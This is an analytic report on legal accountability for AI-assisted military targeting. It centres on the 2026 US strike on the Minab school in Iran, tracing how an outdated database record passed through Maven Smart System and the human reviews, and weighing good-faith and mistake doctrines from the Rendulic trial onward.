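# Accountability for AI-assisted strike decisions when information is incomplete and divided

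## How AI targeting aids work and who holds which information

Military targeting is the process of choosing what to attack, in what order and by what means, and software now does a growing share of it. The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI into its forces. The project's main product, Maven Smart System, helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran in February 2026. That was ten times what had been possible before, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. One of that day's strikes destroyed an elementary school in the town of Minab, and people have argued since then about who should be held accountable.

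The law of war, also called international humanitarian law or the law of armed conflict, judges those who plan and approve a strike largely by what they knew and what they should have found out. This works reasonably well when one officer has all the information about a target. More often, that information is divided among analysts, databases, companies, allies and commanders. An armed force can then have a fact that would have stopped a strike while nobody in charge of the strike knows it.

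### What the software does

An AI targeting aid is software that uses AI to find, rank or describe possible targets for people who decide on strikes. Policy papers usually call it an AI decision-support system (AI-DSS). *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, lists three things such software can do: describe (filter and flag information), predict (for example, forecast troop movements) and prescribe (nominate targets or propose a course of action). A single system may do any or all of these. A strike recommendation is an output that proposes a person or object for attack, with or without a confidence score.

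Maven Smart System, which Palantir integrates, handles most of the targeting process on one screen. According to CSIS, the version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models label objects in drone and satellite imagery and draw a yellow box around each. A user can select an object, compare the aircraft or missiles within reach by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch the result. Large language models, until now Anthropic's Claude, let staff ask questions in ordinary language and look for patterns across thousands of detections.

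The main gain is speed. Drew Cukor, the project's founding director, has said that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army targeting cell of roughly 20 people performed as well as an Iraq war cell that had relied on more than 2,000. Much of the old gathering was surely waste, but analysts who get a fact from its source also tend to notice how old it is, and a display that combines many sources can hide a fact's age.

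Unlike an AI targeting aid, an autonomous weapon, once activated, identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. It need not contain AI, and some people count landmines as autonomous weapons. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a soldier, it attacks the civilian, whereas the same mistake by a targeting aid leads to harm only if a person accepts the output and acts on it. Blanchard and Bruun concede that the distinction can be unclear, as with the American Patriot missile system, which has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages by itself.

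The human decision also matters less than it appears to if the software has already determined what the human looks at. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, studied Israel's reported use of such aids since October 2023 and argued that they had moved into the core tasks of identifying, selecting and nominating targets. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, point out that Maven began as a tool for analysing video and became a targeting tool as operators experimented with it. A legal review of the first use would not cover the second.

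### One fixed target, from record to strike

Suppose an adversary's navy has had a barracks inside a walled compound for twenty years. American doctrine would treat a strike on it as deliberate targeting, which staff prepare in advance, rather than dynamic targeting of things that turn up during operations. *JP 3-60* (2018), the U.S. Department of Defense's manual on joint targeting, sets out a six-phase cycle: the commander's objectives, target development, analysis of available weapons, the commander's decision, execution, and assessment. Phases may overlap or run at the same time.

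The barracks enters this cycle as a database record. The United States has long kept such records in the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB). *Defense Intelligence* (2020), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditor, distinguishes three roles: contributors, who supply source material such as imagery; producers, who write the authoritative record; and consumers, who use it, often through another program. Hundreds of planning and operations tools connected to MIDB, yet people had to update its records largely by hand.

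Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016), only accounts with a "responsible producer" code can create, change or delete records in the controlled part of the database. An analyst without the code who sees a new wall across the compound has to submit a change request and wait for a producer to review it.

When planners want the barracks as a target, somebody nominates it. Staff then build an electronic target folder containing the images, the intelligence, and the planning and legal information. If the folder passes a quality-control review, the barracks joins a list of candidates. Intelligence staff then vet the target by checking that the underlying intelligence is accurate, which is the step most likely to catch a bad record. Validation follows, which some commands assign to their intelligence directorate and others to operations. In 2016 the Joint Chiefs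 listed vetting among the steps necessary to move a target forward, but The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, a summary of press reporting on the Iran campaign, calls it optional under current doctrine.

The AI probably did not discover a fixed target like this one. Albergotti (2026) reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that the military's AI mostly helps to identify unknown or moving targets, while static ones come from lists that the United States has compiled over decades. The aid combines the barracks' record with other data, ranks the target against the operation's objectives and matches it to a weapon. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) places Maven between the first intelligence inputs and the later stages of review. An error in the record is therefore present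 before the software uses it, and later reviewers may see it only as part of a finished recommendation.

Staff then estimate the harm to civilians. They must identify the nearest civilian concern within a set radius of the target, with its distance and direction, or state in the folder that there is none. This check also depends on the record. If part of the compound has become a clinic but the record still labels the whole compound military, the clinic does not show up as a nearby civilian building because it is recorded as part of the target.

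The staff judge advocate, the command's lawyer, advises on the law of war and the rules of engagement. The commander, or a delegate, approves a prioritised list of targets. Former military officials told Albergotti that human reviewers recheck the targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike and can ask for a computer-vision comparison of older and newer images if something seems off. The launch crew gets an aimpoint. After the strike, analysts assess the physical damage, the loss of function and how the munition performed, and advise on whether to strike again. None of these assessments directly tests whether the building was a barracks. A separate assessment of collateral damage exists, but in 2016 the Joint Chiefs of Staff noted that the literature on assessment did not yet include it.

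### What each party can see

The table gives the usual position of each party. Real cases vary a good deal, and one organisation can fill several of these roles.

| Party | Typically knows | Typically cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Imagery and reports on the site; personal doubts about them | Whether the site is on a strike list; whether anyone acted on a note |
| Database keeper | The official record, its age and who may edit it | Material in unconnected systems; how each connected tool uses the record |
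| Supplier | How the software combines and ranks data; how it did in tests | Whether the customer's data are true; often, the particular target |
| Software operator | The combined picture and the ranking | What the sources left out; why a model ranked one target above another |
| Lawyer | The target folder, the harm estimate, the rules of engagement | Facts that nobody put in the folder |
| Commander | The objectives, the time pressure, the staff's advice | Most of the raw intelligence; doubts that never left a lower office |
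| Ally | Its own intelligence and whatever its partner releases | The partner's sources and full target file |

A targeting aid can have several suppliers. For Maven, Palantir integrated the platform, Anthropic provided the language model, and a government body, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, produced computer-vision models. Each knew its own component best. Palantir told the Los Angeles Times that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government keeps primary responsibility for data quality, but added that the people who use such tools often come to understand them differently from what the contract says. An operator may therefore assume the software has checked something that the supplier considers the customer's job.

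Allies may also not mean the same thing by "target". The United States entered a reservation to *AJP-3.9*, NATO's targeting doctrine, stating that it defines the word more narrowly than NATO does and keeps the right to follow its own doctrine in coalition operations. Foreign disclosure rules determine which parts of an American file an ally sees. Disclosure is a slow process that Maven now partly automates.

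### Missing, out of date, withheld, or in the wrong place

People say after a bad strike that "the intelligence was wrong". That can mean several things, and they point to different people.

Information is missing when nobody on the attacking side collected it, as when no one photographed a compound after a clinic opened there. Questions about the gap should go to the people who decide where to point the satellites, who may have had good reasons to point them elsewhere.

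Target information can be correct when it is recorded and later go out of date. The Decoder reports that target data for Syria in the mid-2010s were sometimes 10 or 20 years old. A reader can at least check the age of the information if the system shows it. CNN reported that American target records on Iran carried warnings that some entries were outdated and needed review, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*.

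Sometimes a person or organisation has information and withholds it from others, usually because of secrecy rules. A supplier may also withhold test results it regards as commercially sensitive. Withholding information can be lawful, but someone decided to do it and can be asked why.

The most awkward case is information that someone recorded where the people preparing the strike do not look. At least two American intelligence databases have never been connected to the authoritative target database, MIDB, The Decoder reports. The organisation "knew" what was in such a database only in the sense that it had the information stored. MIDB also held no publicly available information, so a clinic could advertise its opening hours online and still not appear in MIDB.

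Connecting the systems would help with the last problem, but it also lets errors spread further. AFCEA, an association for military communications, reported that one mistake in a data source had spread to hundreds of intelligence records. Analysts found it with MARS, the planned successor to MIDB, and corrected the records 21 hours faster than they could have in the old system. MARS is also meant to take in public information. Defense Daily's *DIA's New Military Intelligence Platform Nearing Full Operational Capability* put full operation in early 2026, but The Decoder describes the changeover as years behind schedule.

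### The basic rules, and four kinds of accountability

The main targeting rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty. The United States is not a party to the treaty but accepts many of its rules as customary law.

- **Distinction:** attackers may aim only at combatants, at civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting, and at military objectives.
- **Proportionality:** they may not attack if the civilian harm they should expect would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
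- **Precautions:** they must take constant care to spare civilians, which includes doing everything feasible to verify that a target is military.

Assaad and Dorsey add that nobody can outsource these duties to technology: commanders remain responsible for verifying targets whatever software they use.

When a strike breaks one of these rules, the state is the first to answer for it. Under the Protocol, a party to a conflict is responsible for everything members of its armed forces do, and it must pay compensation if the case demands it. No court has to find an individual guilty first. In principle, divided information therefore hinders state responsibility less than any other form of accountability, but it can be hard to enforce against an unwilling state.

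Civil liability means that victims sue a government, a company or an individual for damages in a domestic court. In the United States, these suits are unlikely to succeed. The Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue the government for negligence, excludes claims that arise from wartime combat activities or in a foreign country.

Military discipline ranges from a reprimand or loss of command to a court-martial. It can apply to mere carelessness, since the American offence of dereliction of duty includes neglect. But it applies only to people under military authority, which generally excludes a supplier's engineers.

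Criminal liability attaches to individuals and usually requires a guilty state of mind, so a breach of the law of war need not be a war crime. If an officer never checks the date on the barracks file and so approves a strike on a clinic, the officer has failed to take feasible precautions and the state has broken the law. But the statute of the International Criminal Court, which the United States has not joined, does not make failing to take precautions a crime. It criminalizes intentionally directing an attack against civilians or civilian objects, and launching an attack knowing that the civilian harm will be clearly excessive. An officer who sincerely believes the clinic is a barracks does not obviously fit either description.

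In 2015, a US airstrike hit a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. US Central Command's investigators found that some of those involved had broken the law of war but had not meant to hit a hospital. Citing the lack of intent, the command did not call the strike a war crime. Sixteen people faced disciplinary or administrative measures instead of criminal charges.

A sincere mistake supports this defence only up to a point. *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran*, from the Asser Institute, a Dutch centre for international law, describes circumstances in which the failure of precautions is so apparent, and the result so foreseeable, that the people who chose the target could hardly deny that they intended the result or consciously accepted the risk of it. Courts and states disagree on whether accepting a risk is enough for a war crime.

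## The Minab school strike: who knew what

Most of what is public about who knew what before the Minab strike comes from officials who spoke anonymously. Satellite images of the site are public, and news organisations have verified video of a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the naval base beside the school. But the accounts of an analyst's remarks in 2019, the database warnings, the software's role and the missing reviews all rest on unnamed sources. Some of these sources worked on the Pentagon's internal investigation, while others had only been briefed on it or knew the targeting process. They broadly agree that the United States hit the school because an old record still listed the building as military, but they disagree about how much AI had to do with it.

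### From naval building to school

The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school shared a block with a naval base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, and the school's building had once been part of that base. The New York Times (2026) used satellite images to determine that a fence was built between them sometime from 2013 to 2016. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) dated the wall to 2015 and the separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016. By about 2017, the watchtowers near the building were gone, and the school had three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls. In 2022, further walls separated a medical clinic from the rest of the compound.

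The school's opening date is less certain. Officials told The New York Times that the building had not always been a school and that they did not know exactly when the school opened. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, an analysis of the strike, puts the opening at least a decade before the war. By 2026 the school had its own website and was active on social media, according to Reuters findings reported by Military Times. It also appeared in Iranian business listings. The Post adds that the school may still have had ties to the Guard's navy, so a report connecting the site with the Guard may have been true.

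### The record that nobody corrected

Each potential target in the American database has a "basic encyclopedia" number, and one agency must keep the information under that number current. A person familiar with the process told The Washington Post that for Minab this was probably either the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which runs the database, or the intelligence staff of US Central Command. Only the source may have been unsure which it was, but if the two offices were also unsure, each could have left the work to the other.

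The data that DIA sent to Central Command listed the school building as a military target. In March, investigators did not yet know how the outdated data had reached Central Command or whether DIA had newer data. People briefed on the inquiry told The New York Times that Iran's navy had never been a top priority for DIA, which concentrated on Iranian missiles, China and North Korea. Intelligence officers are supposed to check old DIA data against imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, but the imagery in use for Minab was seven years old.

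One analyst noticed the changes. The fullest account, the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), reports that the analyst entered remarks about the site in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, while examining possible future targets in Iran. The tool had no link to MIDB, the official target database, and the remarks never reached commanders. The New York Times had earlier reported what is probably the same episode, in which an analyst noticed the building looked like a school and told one other person.

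The public accounts are vague about what the remarks said. This matters because a note that new walls had gone up would be a reason to look again, but a note that the building was now a school would be a reason to take it off the list.

The later reviews are harder to explain than the lost note. Staff reviewed the building several more times in the following years without updating the database. It is not publicly known what information they had. If they had only the existing record and the old images, they had no independent evidence to check the record against. In a July letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Kaine (2026) asked why the school had stayed on the list for years after the analyst's warning, what formal procedures analysts have for reporting a concern, and what happens to a target after someone raises one.

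Updating old target records takes a lot of work. In 2017, when relations with North Korea deteriorated, American intelligence staff began updating several thousand targets there. Even with satellites taking new images, they needed more than a year to update the critical information. In the final weeks before the war with Iran, by contrast, planners added hundreds of locations to the target set. It is unclear whether the school was one of them, though a former senior defence official told the Post he would be surprised if it had not already been on a list.

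The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026, after the strike, but kept MIDB as the authoritative source for both target lists and no-strike lists. An outdated entry can therefore keep a school on the target list and off the no-strike list.

### Warnings about the data

Senior commanders may have known more about the state of the records than the story of the lost note suggests. *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, by Cohen for CNN, reported that they had bypassed database warnings about severely outdated Iranian records. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war, and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), the warnings were part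 of the platform on which staff develop targets.

If this is right, the commanders had reason to doubt their data in general, but not necessarily the data on this building. A warning about much of a country's target list is easier to disregard than a warning about one address, and the reports do not make clear which kind the commanders saw.

### Into Maven

In the last days of February the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air assault. Planners looked for strikes that would paralyse Iran's military before it could respond, and the Guard's navy was high on Central Command's list. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven Smart System with its old classification, and the system listed it among the recommended targets for the first day. Officials involved in the investigation told the Los Angeles Times that Maven did in several minutes much of the target-list preparation that had taken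 staff hours in past conflicts.

On this account, staff gave the software a building that already had a military label, and the software ranked it as though the label were true. The software therefore did not find the school or mislabel it.

Accounts of the other steps differ. According to the Post, Maven suggested targets, issued precise coordinates and set priorities. The New York Times reported that Central Command officers created the coordinates for this strike from DIA data. Both could be true if the officers did that work in Maven. One of the Post's sources understood that the building was on the list as a factory. Another knew of an arms depot in the same area and could not say whether the military had confused the two.

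UN investigators give a different reason for the strike. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, they found that the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. If so, the old database entry would not fully explain the strike, because somebody would also have had a newer report and failed to check it.

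Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. The officials who described this expectation did not know where it came from, and Palantir denies that finding such flaws was its job. After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said it had already caught some anomalies. Such a check was therefore technically feasible, even if nobody had asked for it before February.

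The CNN report makes the staff's expectation look stranger because, if both accounts are accurate, some people at Central Command were counting on the software to warn them while their superiors were setting similar warnings aside. It is unclear whether Maven was the platform that carried those warnings.

### The human reviews

People still had to consider the recommendation. During vetting, staff would discuss new imagery and any disagreement about what a site is, so the analyst's remarks would have been useful if anyone had been able to find them. Doctrine makes this step optional, but one former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it for the opening day of a campaign would be "unthinkable". Central Command did vet targets before the war, but according to The Decoder, it remains unclear whether it put them through the optional process. Three people familiar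 with vetting told the Post that older targets may not have had an updated review.

The volume of work was itself a problem. If one officer spent only ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets, the work would take about a week without sleep. Central Command had many officers, and analysts had prepared some of the targets long before, but the order for a massive first day left less time to finalise them. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, sees a longstanding shortage of skilled people. He told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had withered as a career during two decades of counterterrorism and that by 2017 he could hardly find people to do it. He does not think this excuses a command that fails to verify its intelligence.

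Lawyers would normally have reviewed the target too. Just Security points out that a legal review based on DIA's old classification would not have exposed the error. A lawyer could still have asked for the date of the latest image, but there is no public record of whether anyone did, or of who approved the target. A three-star commander usually approves targets, or someone more senior if the target is sensitive.

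The Pentagon's civilian-harm teams might have looked at the site differently, but they were not involved. The Biden administration had built them up after a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021. The programme, which the Pentagon formalised in 2022, had about 200 people, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*. Hegseth then dismantled most of it. People with direct knowledge said headcount across several teams fell by roughly 90 percent, to fewer than 20. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, though the command refilled a handful of posts during the war.

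No member of the team reviewed the Minab site. Officials involved in the investigation attributed this both to the cuts and to a decision to leave the team out of planning, so even a fully staffed team might not have seen the target. Such reviews were never mandatory, but they had become routine. The officials could not say whether one would have raised questions about Minab. A review seems more likely to have done so than most of the other checks, because these teams begin by mapping where civilians live, work and study rather than with a target's military label.

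### The strike, the dead and the investigation

American and Israeli strikes on Iran began at 9:45 a.m. local time on 28 February. The provincial governor said the school was hit an hour later, according to Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026). Satellite imagery from about 15 minutes before the time he gave shows no damage. But a father who lost two sons told the Post that he reached the school at around 11:20, after a call asking parents to collect their children, and was waiting outside when the first missile struck.

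Accounts also differ on the number of missiles and the time between them. The Los Angeles Times reports that two Tomahawks hit the building and its grounds, and Just Security counts three. The father heard three or four explosions, but the base next door was under attack around the same time, so some may have come from there. He remembered the second and third blasts coming five or ten seconds after the first. In Just Security's version, the principal had time after the first impact to move pupils into a prayer room and telephone parents before a second missile hit that room. If so, someone on the American side may have had time to see the first impact and reconsider.

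Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the UN investigators concluded the school building was the intended point of impact. That finding rules out a stray missile meant for the base. Two Israeli officials told the Post that nobody had cross-checked this target with Israel's military beforehand. It remains unclear whether Israeli intelligence helped identify the target.

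Iranian authorities first gave a toll of at least 175. Iranian state media later reported 168. Some outlets give that figure as the total, while Cohen gives it as the number of children and adds 14 adults. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that the local prosecutor counted 156 dead and UN investigators counted 157, including 123 children. Human Rights Watch (2026) partially checked lists of victims by matching some names with body bags and caskets. There is no final figure, but the two lower counts are probably more reliable because they were made separately and nearly agree.

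Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible. Analysts finished the first two stages of damage assessment within a week. The third, in which DIA normally reviews all the imagery and other intelligence, had not begun by early July. Cohen's sources called this unprecedented for such an important strike and said the Pentagon was in "damage control". A US official replied that an independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage.

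Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, had ordered that investigation and given it to an Air Force general from outside the command. The general submitted a report in April. Central Command has held it since, saying the failures went back years and needed further examination. Only a handful of officers could see what the people involved in the strike had told investigators, even though commanders still attacking Iran might have learned from it. In September the UN mission called the strike a war crime. By early December 2026 there was no sign that the Pentagon had released its own report.

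### What each party held

The table is based on the press accounts above. The last column lists questions that each party could have asked with the information it already had.

| Party | What it held | What it lacked | What it could have asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst in 2019 | Images of changes at the site | A link from the tool to the target database | Has anyone corrected the official record? |
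| Later reviewers | The building's existing record | Apparently, the 2019 remarks | How old is the newest image? |
| DIA | The official record; possibly newer information | Staff time for a low-priority target set | Which Iranian records are overdue for review? |
| Imagery agency | Satellite images, including any recent ones of Minab | Not publicly known | Does the building still match its label? |
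| Central Command's targeting staff | DIA's data and Maven's ranking | Recent imagery; the 2019 remarks | Does Maven check the age of its data? |
| Command lawyers | Probably the target folder | Any document that contradicted it | What is the date of the evidence? |
| Senior commanders | Warnings that Iranian data were old, according to CNN's sources | As far as is known, the fact that this was a school | Which first-day targets have a warning? |
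| Civilian-harm team | Methods for mapping civilians | Nine of its ten staff; a role in planning | Is there a school on this block? |
| Palantir | Knowledge of what Maven checked | Probably, any independent knowledge of the site | What do users think the software checks? |
| Israel's military | Its own intelligence on Iran | By its account, notice of this target | Which sites will our ally hit nearby? |

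### How much the AI contributed

Within three weeks of the strike, former officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign told Albergotti that humans were to blame. Officials who spoke to The New York Times also thought new technology was an unlikely cause. Good evidence supports this view, since the label predated Maven's use in the war and people had failed to correct it for years. The CIA made a very similar mistake without modern AI in 1999, when it used outdated maps and gave the military the wrong location for a Yugoslav arms agency. The planners assumed the CIA had verified the site, and American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

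None of the accounts of Minab involves a vision model that mistook a school for a naval building. Pentagon data published in 2024, which critics of Maven sometimes cite, are therefore not much help here. They show that the software correctly identified objects in images about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts.

The criticism of the software concerns what happened after the original error. Officials directly involved in the investigation told the Los Angeles Times that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on the AI in Maven. They also cited the old intelligence, compressed planning and staff cuts. Although these officials were also anonymous, their account deserves more weight on this point than the early ones because it followed months of inquiry. Just Security raises a related concern that a tool like Maven could give an old classification a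 false appearance of analytical confidence. It is not publicly known whether Maven showed staff a confidence score or the age of the data for Minab.

The two accounts are mostly compatible. People created the error and left it in the database, and reliance on Maven may have made them less likely to catch it. In November, O'Connor (2026) reported a similar view in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. Former officials said the systems had largely done what they were programmed to do, while the humans behind them may have been unable to keep up.

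Whether the school would have survived the day without Maven remains in dispute. The record would have been just as wrong, but a staff that needed hours for each target list could not easily have prepared 1,000 strikes for the first day. It might have left Minab for later, or someone might have opened a recent image while putting the file together. The staff might also have bombed the school anyway, much as a bad record led to the bombing in Belgrade. The administration's order created the hurry, and Maven made it possible to carry out that order.

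AI could also have caught the mistake. Albergotti argues that software would probably have done better than the human analysts, since comparing old and new images, or a simple internet search, could have revealed the school. Reviewers could have asked for such a comparison before the strike, but they had little reason to, because the record matched the old images they had.

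## Good faith: when a mistaken strike is excused

Kumar (2026), in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, reports that American officials have insisted the United States would never deliberately attack a school, and that some politicians have called the Minab strike a mistake. The law of war has no special rule on mistakes, so lawyers apply the good-faith standard, under which a court judges a decision by what the decision-maker honestly believed at the time. Most views also require that the belief was reasonable, but this is disputed, and the dispute goes back to a trial over the burning of northern Norway.

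### General Rendulic in Norway

In the autumn of 1944 Lothar Rendulic commanded the German 20th Mountain Army in northern Finland. Finland, until then Germany's ally, made peace with the Soviet Union in September and gave German troops fourteen days to leave, an impossible deadline. Two of Rendulic's three corps had to fight their way some 1,000 kilometres over poor roads to the Norwegian border, and in mid-October Germany recalled his four best divisions, cutting his army roughly in half. On 28 October Hitler ordered him to devastate the Norwegian provinces of Finnmark and Troms. Rendulic passed on the order the next day. In Finnmark his troops removed the inhabitants, except those who evaded evacuation, and destroyed houses, bridges, roads and ports.

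An American military tribunal at Nuremberg tried Rendulic and other generals in 1948 in the Hostages trial. The Hague Regulations of 1907 forbade an army to destroy enemy property unless the necessities of war urgently required it. Rendulic said the destruction had met that standard because he expected Soviet troops to pursue him and wanted to leave them no shelter or transport. They never followed as far as he had expected. In a transcript from the Harvard Law School Nuremberg Trials Project, a general who crossed Finnmark with his brigade that winter testified that it had been clear from the beginning that they would not, since the season made it too difficult to bring large forces through. Rendulic's lawyers replied, in another transcript from the Harvard Law School Nuremberg Trials Project (1948), that nobody could tell whether the destruction had deterred the Soviets.

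The judges accepted that, in hindsight, one could well conclude that the destruction had been unnecessary. But they thought they had to judge the situation as it had appeared to Rendulic. The United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The Hostages Trial* (1949), which reproduces much of the judgment, describes the information he had. He knew that the Soviets had two or three land routes open to them and ships that could land troops behind him. He knew little about their intentions, because extreme cold and short days made air reconnaissance almost impossible. The judges held that, with this information, he could "honestly conclude that urgent military necessity warranted the decision made". They found that he might have been wrong but had committed no crime. They acquitted him on this charge and convicted him on others.

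Under the resulting principle, which lawyers call the Rendulic rule, a court must judge a military decision on the circumstances as they appeared to the decision-maker at the time. The rule does not excuse all ignorance. In the same judgment, the tribunal refused to let generals plead that they had not read the reports sent to their own headquarters.

The acquittal now looks doubtful. Nobuo Hayashi, who co-edited a book on the case, summarised the book's findings in the Lieber Institute's *Honest Errors, the Rendulic Rule, and Modern Combat Decision-Making* (2023). Papers from the time suggest that Rendulic thought some destruction necessary but saw the wholesale burning and forced evacuation as a distraction from his retreat. The plan came from Josef Terboven, the Nazi commissioner for Norway, who wanted the north empty before the exiled government could return to it. If so, Rendulic may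 never have held the belief for which the judges excused him. The prosecutors did not ask why he had burned places under little threat as thoroughly as those under greater threat. The judges took his account of the military situation at face value and did not say where in international law they had found their rule.

States adopted it anyway, and Hayashi does not think the weakness of the case discredits the idea. Modern lawyers usually apply it through the reasonable commander test. Under this test, a commander has not broken the law if a reasonable commander, in the same position and with the same information, could have made the same decision, even if it turns out to be wrong. A commander who errs because nobody checked the information fails the test.

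Rendulic was mistaken about what an enemy would do, which he could only predict. The mistake at Minab was about whether a building was a school, a present fact that anyone can often check with a recent photograph. The case for deferring to a commander's judgement is much weaker when the question requires little judgement.

### Whether an honest belief has to be reasonable

The tribunal wrote of "honest judgment", but it also found that the conditions Rendulic faced were "sufficient" for his conclusion. Lawyers who require only honesty can therefore cite the case, as can those who also require good reasons. Others would disregard the attacker's belief entirely when judging whether an attack was lawful. The three views differ in how they treat an honest mistake.

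| View | A careful officer could have made the same mistake | A careful officer would have avoided it |
|---|---|---|
| Honest belief is enough | Excused | Excused |
| Belief must be honest and reasonable | Excused | Unlawful |
| The target's real status decides | Unlawful, with little or no personal blame | Unlawful, with blame according to fault |

The honest-belief view is strongest in criminal law, where guilt of an intentional crime normally depends on what the person meant to do. Under the International Criminal Court's statute, a mistake of fact excuses a person if it removes the intent the crime requires. Hathaway and Khan (2024), in *"Mistakes" in War*, conclude that an honest belief that the target was not civilian removes that intent, even if the belief was unreasonable. They cite the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller on Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, which pro-Russian separatists shot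 down over Ukraine in 2014, apparently mistaking it for a Ukrainian military transport. Heller argued that if they did make that mistake, they had committed no war crime under either the court's statute or the case law of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. He still thought them guilty of murder under ordinary domestic law, and a Dutch court later convicted three men in their absence.

Gabor Rona, a law professor who helped draft the court's definitions of crimes, applies similar reasoning to states. In *The Iranian School Strike*, he doubts that the Minab strike breached the rule of distinction if the attackers sincerely thought the building belonged to the naval base. But he thinks the United States almost certainly breached the separate rule on precautions, since a look at the site would have shown that it did not resemble a military facility.

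The American position is harder to classify. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual, which Kumar quotes, requires people using force to tell lawful from unlawful targets "in good faith based on the information available to them at the time". Read literally, this requires only honesty. But Joseph Orenstein, in the Just Security analysis of Minab, interprets the American standard as requiring a view that is both reasonable and held in good faith.

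Excusing a mistaken strike on honesty alone favours people who do not look at new evidence. An officer who leaves a new satellite image unopened keeps an honest belief, and therefore the excuse, even though the image might have given a reason to stop.

Marko Milanovic, an international lawyer, developed the reasonable-belief view in blog posts in 2020, after Iran shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran and killed 176 people. As Hathaway and Khan describe his argument, the law already contains a test of reasonableness, because attackers must do everything feasible to verify a target. An unreasonable mistake almost inevitably means that somebody skipped a feasible check and so broke the law. No rule expressly covers a mistake that was both honest and reasonable, but Milanovic infers from the rules as a whole that an attacker who complied with all of them has not broken the law merely because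 a civilian died.

Milanovic illustrates this with two incidents from NATO's 1999 air war against Yugoslavia. In one, a pilot bombed a railway bridge, a lawful target, without knowing that a train was about to cross it. The other is the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which he thinks was an honest but probably unreasonable mistake, since there were many feasible ways to avoid it. The Minab strike resembles the embassy bombing far more than the bridge bombing, because the building was stationary and the attackers had misidentified it well before anyone fired.

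The bridge case also shows that an excuse for one strike may not cover another soon afterward. When the pilot saw the bridge still standing, he fired a second bomb, which hit the train again. The committee that reviewed the campaign for the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal's prosecutor could not agree on whether the second shot was reckless, but it recommended no investigation.

Hathaway and Khan object that Milanovic's test comes close to negligence, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), an influential interpreter of the law of war, does not consider enough for the crime of attacking civilians. They acknowledge that he may not have meant it as a criminal test. If he meant it as a test of whether a state broke the law, as his discussion of Iran suggests, their objection is much weaker, because a state can owe compensation for carelessness that would not justify sending anyone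 to prison. On the separate question of criminal intent, Hathaway and Khan argue that outside the International Criminal Court some "mistakes" can be war crimes if the attacker was reckless.

Orenstein argues that whether a strike is lawful depends on what the target actually was. The rule of distinction requires a real military objective, so a sincere but negligent belief does not make an attack on a school lawful, though it may reduce the blame. The interview *AI, international law, and the Minab test* agrees, calling a direct attack on a school with no military objective inside it a clear violation. The best argument for this view is that the rule exists to protect civilians, whose protection should not depend on what the attacker believed about them. This view also suits cases where information is divided among many people, because victims can claim that the state broke the law without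 first finding out who should have known better.

If only the truth counts, however, a commander who made every possible check and fell for an elaborate enemy deception has still broken the law. This also raises the question of why the treaty requires "everything feasible" if an attacker who does that can still be in breach. Defenders of the view can answer that a breach need not imply blame, and that verification is a separate duty. This answer is more persuasive for states, which can pay compensation without anyone being guilty, than for an officer, who would probably object to being told that he broke the law of war, even without blame.

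The choice between these views may matter less for Minab than one would expect from the debate. If someone omitted a feasible check, Milanovic, Rona and Orenstein would all find that the United States broke the law, though for somewhat different reasons. They would disagree only if the people involved had checked carefully and still been wrong.

### The April 2026 exchange

An unusually direct argument about whether anyone had been unreasonable began five weeks after the strike. On 2 April, more than 100 US-based experts published an open letter about the war in Just Security, *Over 100 International Law Experts Warn* (2026). The signatories included senior professors, former government legal advisers and former military lawyers. Hathaway and Rona were among the organisers.

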